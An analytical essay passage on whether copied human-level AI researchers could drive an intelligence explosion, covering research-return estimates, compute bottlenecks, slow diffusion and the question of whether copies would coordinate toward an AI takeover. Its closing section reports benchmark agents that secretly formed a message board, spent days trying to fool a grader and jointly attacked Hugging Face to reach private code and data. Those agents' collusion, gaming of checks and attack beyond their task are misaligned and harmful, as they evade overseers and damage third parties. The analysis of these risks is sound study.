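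A λ of 1.2 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubled the work done, which is the opposite of a penalty. But progress can accelerate even when λ is below 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio of λ to β is still 1.2, though each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. Progress speeds up if the ratio is above 1, and how sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β.

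Taken literally, the case with a λ of 1.2 fits infinitely many doublings into 232 days. That cannot happen, because a chip performs a finite number of operations per second and any program needs some minimum number of operations to do a researcher's job. As the software approaches that minimum, further improvements become harder to find, and the ratio falls below 1.

Even before it reaches any limit, this acceleration is far too slow for an immediate take-off. The 26th doubling is the first to take less than a day. By then, more than seven months have passed and the software is over 30 million times better than at the start.

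Even the slowing case produces six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, in the first eleven months. New chips would also keep arriving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that computing power for running models grows roughly 2.5-fold a year. If the workforce grows with both the chips and the software, the growth rate of the software eventually settles at λ/(β − λ) times that of the chips. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 1, software would improve about 8.5-fold every year for as long as the supply of chips kept growing at that rate. This would be very fast progress, but not an explosion, because the growth rate would stay steady.

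### Estimating the ratio

λ is hard to measure by itself, but history gives some evidence about λ/β. When growth is steady, this ratio equals the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, which Eth and Davidson call *r*. If research effort grew twice as fast as knowledge, *r* would be about 0.5 and the loop would slow down.

They collect estimates from several kinds of software, most of them by Epoch AI.

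| Kind of software | Doublings per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Learning by trial and error, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure in the table is much weaker evidence. It compares a 28% yearly improvement in typical algorithms with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

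These estimates mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, so Eth and Davidson raise their guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, while the scenario holds computing power constant. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, but that nobody can be confident either way.

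To illustrate the range, they assume a λ of 1 and a first doubling that takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. If *r* is 3, which is well above their adjusted range, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Doublings would take less than a day only after about eleven weeks, so even this ratio gives a fast take-off rather than an immediate one.

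The data are too poor to settle whether the ratio is above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for image recognition, learning by trial and error, and language models, but they are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. They also rely on measures of research effort and of progress that are both "very imperfect".

### How much progress in the first year?

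Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, base a forecast on the ratio. They imagine an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while its stock of chips stays the same. The company would then do 900 times as much thinking, but its progress would increase by a smaller factor.

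In their model, thinking and computing power for experiments each count for half of research effort. With their middle value of 0.6 for λ, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, and making each of them 30 times faster adds a further factor of 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. They also drew on a survey in which five AI researchers guessed how much such a workforce would accelerate AI progress as a whole. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5, and they convert that average to 10 times for software alone. To be cautious, they settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a middle value of 8.

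Davidson and Houlden estimate *r* by starting from the figure of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because better training makes the copies more capable and lets them run on less computing power, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They reduce it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that each larger generation of hardware used to allow, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by the time such a system exists. Several of these steps change the figure by almost half or more, so an error in any one of them could move the result below 1. Davidson and Houlden allow for anything from 0.4 to 3.6.

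They also need to estimate how far software can improve. They suppose that training the first such system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, while a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ over thirty years of learning. That suggests room for a 10,000-fold improvement, or four factors of ten, before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Evolution presumably didn't find the best possible way to learn, so they add more room, for a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. They admit that these estimates involve a fair amount of guesswork.

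Running the model many times with different values gives these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely produce coherent text, from the first version of ChatGPT. A jump of that size within a year would be startling, especially if it started from systems that already matched human researchers, but it would still be slower than the progress in the *AI 2027* scenario. Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the one in that scenario.

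In the middle case, though, the feedback loop adds little speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies. An initial eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to 11 days. If every other input also takes its middle value, the loop shortens it further, to just under 10 days, over the first twelve weeks, and then it lengthens again. The year contains about 26 doublings, compared with four in an ordinary year. Nearly all of the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, which depends much more on premise 4 than on premise 5.

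The model's inputs are less reliable than its neat results might suggest. On LessWrong, where the paper appeared as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a commenter complained that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five lab employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake formality for evidence. Davidson and Houlden largely agree. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. They also point out that earlier, weaker systems may already have made the easy discoveries, leaving less for the first human-level copies to find.

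Training time is another obstacle, since the largest training runs take months. Copies can improve the software around an existing model in the meantime, but they cannot run on a new model until it has been trained. Eth and Davidson reply that researchers could use some of their gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could make its runs three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain to put into a better model. When Davidson and Houlden allowed for this, their probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. However, the shortest period they considered was four months, and a take-off within days would leave no time for even one training run of ordinary length.

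### Copies do not create chips

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, and most tests need chips. A million copies would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. This is the main objection to premise 5, and its strength depends on how far good thinking can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, research needs both, and the scarcer one holds it back. The table shows how research effort rises when a company adds researchers but no computing power, assuming the two start out equally important and ignoring the parallelisation penalty.

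| σ | 900 times the researchers | A million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 times the effort | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 30 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | Just under 2 times |

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1. If it were 0.5, their 900-fold increase in thinking would not even double research effort, and further copies would add almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for runaway progress in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, discoveries must get easier as software improves. But if discoveries did get easier, human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

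They then tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace people with computing power, they should have responded by buying a lot more of it per employee.

Their first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which would make thinking and computing power good substitutes. The second gave −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

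The two calculations disagree because they count different things as the research input that companies combine with labour. The first counts arithmetic operations. As their price fell, companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that they replaced labour. The second counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

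Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two calculations. The data for the first are somewhat better, but if it were right, the answer should not have changed when they allowed for the size of the largest models, and it changed completely. Both rest on only 27 yearly observations. The weakest part is the figure for research computing power, which Whitfill and Wu based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that proportion to every company in every year, so the second calculation assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

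The objection also depends on whether experiments have to be full-size. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Tireless researchers could catch faults before an experiment began, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions for existing models. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments of a given size.

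That last reply fails if researchers must always test near the scale of the newest model. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but a company that uses the freed computing power to train a more powerful model also needs more demanding experiments. The number of full-size experiments then stays the same, as Whitfill and Wu observe. Davidson and Houlden use a similar point to suggest that freezing the stock of chips might do less damage than it seems. If growing stocks never let companies run more full-size experiments, then past progress did not depend on running more of them. But the human workforce grew slowly by comparison, and nobody has seen what happens when the amount of thinking increases 900-fold while the number of experiments stays the same.

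### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the whole idea of runaway progress. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper "Against the singularity hypothesis", Thorstad thinks AI is unlikely to become many times more intelligent than any person within months or years, and he would need stronger evidence than the idea's supporters have produced so far to believe otherwise.

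One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies kept adding researchers and money. By one leading estimate, research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period.

That is a severe decline, but it would not stop the feedback loop. If the pace of doubling stayed constant while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have risen eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. Capacity doubled about 21 times over the same years. That is about 5 doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1, and Eth and Davidson report similar figures for computing hardware. Better chips could not do the research themselves, so hardware progress did not explode. It depended on researchers from universities, whose number grew slowly.

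Thorstad's other reasons are harder to answer with a ratio. One is that progress in AI depends on many components, and any essential one that cannot improve quickly will hold back the rest. Another is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

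When Davidson and Houlden say that software has doubled, they mean that the improvement is as useful as having twice as many copies, not that each copy is twice as intelligent. Intelligence may grow more slowly than software, but its growth can still accelerate. If each doubling of software adds a fixed amount of ability and takes less time than the last, ability rises faster and faster. The limits on software then determine how many doublings there are.

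The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and offered the computing pioneer Alan Turing as an example. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the relation sometimes holds, whereas an explosion requires it to keep holding as intelligence increases. Davidson and Houlden's model is consistent with his point, since *r* falls with every doubling and, in the middle case, drops below 1 after about eight doublings. Thorstad also faults Bostrom for assuming that hardware had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, when the effort had grown enormously.

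Some readers of Harris's summary were unconvinced. One pointed out that standard economic models allow explosive growth even with strongly diminishing returns, if AI can replace human labour and growth pays for more AI. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive. He offers them as one of several reasons for doubt and asks for a strong argument on the other side. The defender also distinguished accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. On that distinction, Davidson and Houlden's middle case is mostly accelerated growth.

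Another reader thought that the argument from bottlenecks ignored how far one ingredient can replace another. A company that runs short of data can use more computing power to generate it, and one that runs short of ideas can train a larger model. In a software explosion, however, the supply of chips is fixed, and both remedies require more computing power. A third reader argued that people are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves. If so, AI may be able to become much more intelligent than people, but this is little evidence of how quickly copies could reach that level.

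### Measurements from the laboratories

AI already does some AI research, so the loop should be partly visible. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithms that, by the company's own account, cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. This shows that the loop exists but is far weaker than premise 5 requires.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues attempt a broader test. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their answer depends on the product of three numbers: the return to research (again the ratio λ/β), the amount by which more capable AI increases research effort, and the amount by which better algorithms make AI more capable. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product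 exceeds 1.

Using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, they calculate that for AI progress to become self-sustaining, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived is around 9% per point. Over ten points, that would make researchers about 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase required. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be strengthening, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

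The 9% comes from a rough calculation based on reported speed-ups among AI engineers. An engineer who writes code twice as fast may not discover twice as much, particularly when experiments take up most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that experiments and other runs that never reached a public product used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. That estimate is very different from the one-third ratio Whitfill and Wu relied on, although the two figures may not count the same things.

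The return to research is no better known. Published estimates of how fast frontier algorithms improve range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. If they grew 2.5-fold and were a fair measure of research effort, the return would be between 1 and 2.5. But effort also includes computing power, which has grown faster than staff, so the true return could be below 1.

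Even if the loop is weak today, it might not stay weak with human-level copies. Current systems do only part of a researcher's job, and people do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all need doing, some of which only people can do. Cheaper copies increase the amount of work done on tasks that AI can already do, but only more capable copies reduce the share left to people. A system that met premise 1 would reduce that share to zero, which could make the feedback much stronger. Shortages of computing power for experiments, which the model deliberately leaves out, would remain.

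The loop could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster on a given chip. If the routines that do a model's arithmetic already use half of a chip's capacity, perfecting them can at most double the model's speed. Progress would surge until the copies had used up such gains, then slow to the pace of whatever was harder to improve. Copies might also become extremely good at optimising algorithms without getting much better at other work.

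Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research, or on how fast that amount is growing. Such data would help show whether copied researchers are already speeding up their own development.

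## How quickly would the copies' work change the rest of the world?

Even if the first five premises hold, and a company has millions of tireless human-level workers and steadily improving AI, all of this is still inside data centres. Premise 6 is that nothing outside the computers holds the effects back for long.

How quickly the copies' work would change the rest of the world depends on the product. A new website feature can reach every user within an hour of being finished, but a new medicine takes many years.

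### A drug from design to prescription

If the copies set out to develop a pill that prevents heart attacks, they would first have to choose a biological target and design a molecule that acts on it. Much of this is reading, calculation and argument, so a large number of copies could plausibly do years of it in weeks. A laboratory would then have to make the molecule, test it on cells, and give it to animals for months to see whether it harms them.

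Trials in people come next. The copies could plan them overnight and analyse the results as they arrive, but they can't make heart disease develop faster in the volunteers. A larger trial would record the same number of heart attacks sooner, but it would still miss any side effect that takes three years to appear. After the trials, officials have to approve the drug, factories have to make it, insurers have to agree to pay for it, and doctors have to trust it enough to prescribe it.

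The durations in this table are only illustrative, but they show where the copies would save time.

| Step | People alone | With copies | What takes up the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the molecule | 3 years | 1 month | Checking ideas against experiments |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | 1 year | Chemistry and biology |
| Trials in people | 7 years | 5 years | Recruiting volunteers and waiting for results |
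| Approval | 1 year | 6 months | Officials' decisions and factory inspections |
| Manufacture and wide use | 2 years | 1 year | Equipment, insurers, doctors' and patients' habits |
| Total | 15 years | About 7.6 years | |

Design becomes 36 times faster, but the drug arrives only about twice as fast. More copies would hardly shorten the total time, because almost none of the remaining time is spent thinking.

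The copies could work on many more drugs at once, though, if there were enough laboratories and volunteers. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so copies that were better at predicting failures would also save a lot of effort. Medicine might change completely within ten years, even if no new drugs reached pharmacies in the first year.

Covid-19 vaccines show how far people can shorten the other steps when they badly want to. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use that December, after the company had overlapped the stages of testing and the government had paid for manufacturing in advance. Eleven months was very fast for a vaccine, but an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only a few days.

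### Old machines and old habits

Brooks (2017) lists seven mistakes people make about AI, the last of which is overestimating how quickly it will be deployed. Web companies can release new code almost hourly because each extra copy costs very little and they can easily withdraw a faulty version. Brooks thinks this leads people in the software business to expect the same pace everywhere. But physical equipment is expensive to replace, so its owners keep it for decades.

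Brooks's best examples come from factories, where he had seen computers still running Windows 3.0, a 1990 product. Most factories rely on a type of controller introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays, and technicians still program it as if they were wiring relays together. To change how a plant operates, consultants spend weeks working out what is there, and then tradespeople rewire it. One large manufacturer of this equipment told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

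Copies could do much of the consultants' work if somebody gave them the plans or photographed the cabinets, but they couldn't do the rewiring. Owners also choose some of the delay. They leave an old machine alone when a new one would be only slightly better and stopping production would be expensive. If a competitor halved its costs, the same owners might act much sooner.

Brooks's mixed record of predictions shows that an ability can arrive much sooner than a sceptic expects and still take a long time to spread. He wrote in the same essay that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, which is no longer true. His forecast for self-driving cars has held up better. A German team's van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway in 1987, and Brooks thought real deployment could take four to six decades from then, which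 means between 2027 and 2047. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but nearly all cars still need a driver.

Factories were also slow to adopt electric motors. In *On the Dynamo and Email*, Newport retells this history from the work of the economic historian Paul David. Around 1900, most factories had a central steam engine that turned overhead shafts, with belts running from the shafts to closely packed machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with one big motor. Putting a small motor on each machine worked better, but it took decades to become normal. Copies might have thought of that layout in an afternoon, but somebody would still have had to rebuild the factories.

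The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have based a general account of AI on such delays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Each proceeds at its own speed, and they expect the economic and social transformation to take decades. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) divides adoption into individuals learning to use a product and organisations or laws changing to suit it. The second is less predictable because many people have to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

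They also insist that releasing a product (deployment) is different from people adopting it (diffusion). OpenAI could offer its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to all ChatGPT users at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to select the right model automatically. So a better product can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption that looked like human habit.

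In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes these figures, accuses the pair of choosing measures that suit their case, and argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. The IMF (2025) is less pessimistic about speed than Narayanan and Kapoor. It calls AI's contribution to productivity so far modest, but expects the effect to come faster than that of earlier general-purpose technologies if the history of computers and the internet is any guide.

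All of this evidence concerns tools people have to learn to use. A human-level copy would be more like a new employee, who reads the manual, asks questions and adapts to how the office already works. That should make adoption faster than it was for electric motors. But the employer would still have to decide what the copy may see and sign, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

### Several hundred million new employees

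Karnofsky imagines several hundred million copies working for about a year each. One reader who worked through his scenario doubts that people would learn to manage so many new workers within a year, or that most industries could use them. The copies might produce excellent designs, but a design earns money only after prototypes, factories, customer trials, regulatory approval and marketing. The company might have only six months to two years before competitors caught up, and they would be lobbying against it during that time.

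Human attention would certainly run short. Checking each of 300 million copies for only five minutes a day would take 25 million hours a day, which is full-time work for more than three million people.

Copies could manage and check other copies, which would provide enough reviewers, but people would then have to trust reports that no person had verified. The same reader suggests that investors would lend against a year's worth of valuable inventions, so the company might survive until they became products. The extra money would not make a drug trial much shorter, however.

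### What happened when programmers sped up

Software should be the easiest test for premise 6, since it needs no factories or animal tests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that programmers submit for others to check. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

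The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company took ten months to reach its target. A developer's output rose by about 12% at first and then kept growing with use. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by the end, with company-wide changes accounting for the rest of the doubling. They can't be sure of the exact size of AI's effect, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

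Checking the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

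This can support either side. People could not keep up with even a doubling, let alone a thousandfold increase. But within months the company removed much of that obstacle by letting AI do the checking, as a defender of the copying argument would predict. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, though this would not reveal every fault, and nobody measured how useful the extra code was. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This resembles Brooks's point about old factories, although the newer projects also used more modern programming technology.

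In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether AI tools increase software releases as well as the amount of code written. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The latest tools raised the number of saved changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Part of that gap arises because the most autonomous agents cannot release software by design, so the researchers calculated no effect on releases for them, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without those agents, saved changes rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

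Customers responded even more slowly. After mid-2025, more new applications appeared on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, and to a much smaller extent on SourceForge. But the total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra applications were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. If the two were equally important, doubling the AI's output would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

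This limit applies as long as people have to do the later stages. A system that met premise 1 could also test, release and advertise the software. The study therefore shows what happens when AI speeds up part of a job, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if AI could do all of it. Even then, human customers would have no more time to try new applications.

### Growth with some tasks left to people

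The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, starts with investment in computing power and better software. As these grow, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. Two things limit this growth in the model: tasks depend on one another, and expanding the stock of chips and other equipment quickly costs more than expanding it gradually. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

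A much simpler calculation shows how the remaining human tasks limit growth. Suppose all tasks are equally important, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and copies can do a share *s* of them in unlimited amounts. If the people who did those tasks stop working, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the limit is 1/(1 − *s*)². *GATE* allows for both extremes.

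| Share of tasks that copies can do | Highest output if displaced people stop working | Highest output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Human-level AI, as defined here, can do whatever a person can do from a computer. If that were half of all work, even infinitely many copies could at most double or quadruple output until robots took over some of the rest. Such growth within a few years would still be astonishing, but it is unlikely because people whose work was automated would need time to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician or nurse.

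The limits might be too low, since they don't account for inventions that make the remaining human work more productive, such as better tools for the electrician. *GATE* also leaves out the effects of research outside AI, which could be one of the copies' main contributions. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that one planner makes the best possible investments for everyone.

### Which effects could avoid the delays

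An AI company can use its own copies long before the rest of the economy does. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the *AI 2027* scenario, in which superintelligence develops in relative isolation in a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress depends on repeated exchanges between research and real use. A company improving its own software needs no drug trials or new customers, so slow adoption elsewhere is a weak objection to premise 5.

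Narayanan argues that AI has to learn many things from the outside world. Cotra describes Narayanan's reasoning in their conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to learn from mistakes in real conditions, which takes time, and people may not want it to practise on them. This is convincing for driving, but much less so for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improving AI would still meet obstacles outside the computer. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

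Copies could also shorten official procedures by preparing applications and helping regulators to read them. This works best when everyone wants a quick answer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in competitive fields such as law, greater productivity can intensify the contest. If the builder of a new power station and its opponents each had copies write 10,000 pages of argument, the decision might come no sooner.

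High profits would make everyone try harder to remove the remaining delays, as governments did during the pandemic. A company that expected to earn billions from a new factory would pay for night shifts and order machines before it had a permit. That might cut the time needed to build the factory from three years to one, but hardly to a week.

Most of these delays exist because a useful product needs other people's cooperation. Copies that broke into computer systems or flooded the internet with propaganda would need no permit, factory or willing customer, so they could do serious damage within days. The organisations under attack would still buy, test and install better defences at their usual speed.

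## Would the copies act together?

A million copies able to damage computer systems within days would be far more dangerous if they all worked towards the same goal. Premise 7 is that they would work together in this way. Only the version of the argument in which AI takes power away from people depends on this premise.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would turn on people together and asks whether they would then win. The chance of a takeover is the chance that they turn on people together, multiplied by the chance that they would succeed if they did. Karnofsky argues only that the chance of success is high. If that chance were 90%, a 50% chance of the AIs turning on people together would mean a 45% chance of a takeover, but a 1% chance would mean a takeover chance of under 1%.

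His argument still matters. If he is right, people can't count on being safe just because no single AI is cleverer than they are. Their safety would depend on what the AIs aim at and whether the AIs work together.

A common reply is that copies spread among many owners would balance one another. Karnofsky answers that this would not help if the AIs sided with each other instead of with their owners. His answer again assumes premise 7. When a reader asked why the AIs would do this, Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that AIs seemed at least reasonably likely to share many goals if developers built them all with very similar methods.

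### Reasons to expect unity

Copies with the same weights respond to the same context in the same way, apart from some randomness. If training has given a model an aim of its own, every copy has that aim from the start. Human conspirators have to find each other and work out whom to trust, but a copy could learn a lot about the others from its own reasoning.

In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo could therefore treat millions of copies of a few models as about ten minds, since he was counting sets of values. He adds that nobody is choosing those values at present, because nobody knows how to specify them. If that changed, a chief executive might choose them alone, so Kokotajlo would like a democratic process to decide. He is talking about superintelligent systems that already control robots and much of what people read, a later stage than the first day of human-level AI. The ten minds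 could also be rivals, each with a hundred thousand copies.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies might become more united over time. He expects emulations of the same person to diverge after copying, but thinks evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The capacities and internal coordination of such groups, he thinks, could increase the risk that the groups override human values, but could also help to solve global coordination problems. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects.

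Suppose some emulated engineers insist on running for as long as they like, while others accept deletion whenever a better copy could use the hardware. The second group costs less per finished job, so people who pay for hardware will run more of them. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala write in a short summary of Shulman's paper that the advantages come mostly from how easy it is to duplicate uploads and preserve those with useful traits.

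But selection favours whatever traits the selectors reward. If customers decide which copies run, the copies that survive will be those that make sacrifices for customers. A superorganism loyal to its owner could help that owner seize power, but that would not be an AI takeover.

### Same weights, different sides

Two copies can be rivals even if their aims are worded identically. They share a goal if each aims to make a certain factory run well, but their goals conflict if each aims to keep its own process running and the server has room for only one.

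Even rival copies might cooperate if each knows how alike they are. Suppose two copies can each help or betray the other. If both help, each gets 3 hours of computing time, and if both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A copy gets more time by betraying, whatever the other does. But if a copy expects the other to make the same choice with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* hours from helping and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from betraying. Helping looks better whenever *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to help, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. The case for helping also gets weaker as the copies' contexts diverge.

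Different prompts, owners and tasks give copies different aims. One copy may negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller. In Sumner's translation of Bun, some copies had to find faults in the work of others. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance between very powerful AIs. That could give people time to react, though a war between AIs might be disastrous for people too.

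Copies that share the same weights also share the same flaws. If a developer discovers that a model tends to deceive its users, it can retrain the model once and replace every copy, which no government could do with a disloyal army. But the flaw can be hard to find. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of catching it, while a million copies will misbehave about a hundred times if each runs once.

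### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents acted together without being asked to. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found a way to exchange messages, and many of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

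Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating AI agents at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files. Its claims about the agents' motives are based mainly on the written reasoning.

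The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the required way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started a message board. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right answers. But they expected the grader to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, one commenter called the mistake reasonable because the benchmark's public code does include the check. Still, most of the group's work was based on a single false belief, which is a risk when workers think alike.

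The agents organised themselves quickly. One passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget. While it was active, the second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules for pausing and vetoing each other's plans, but these did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

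On 11 July, hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been active on the board for at least four hours. They gained access to private code and several private database records. Early the next day, many agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators' AI tools had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

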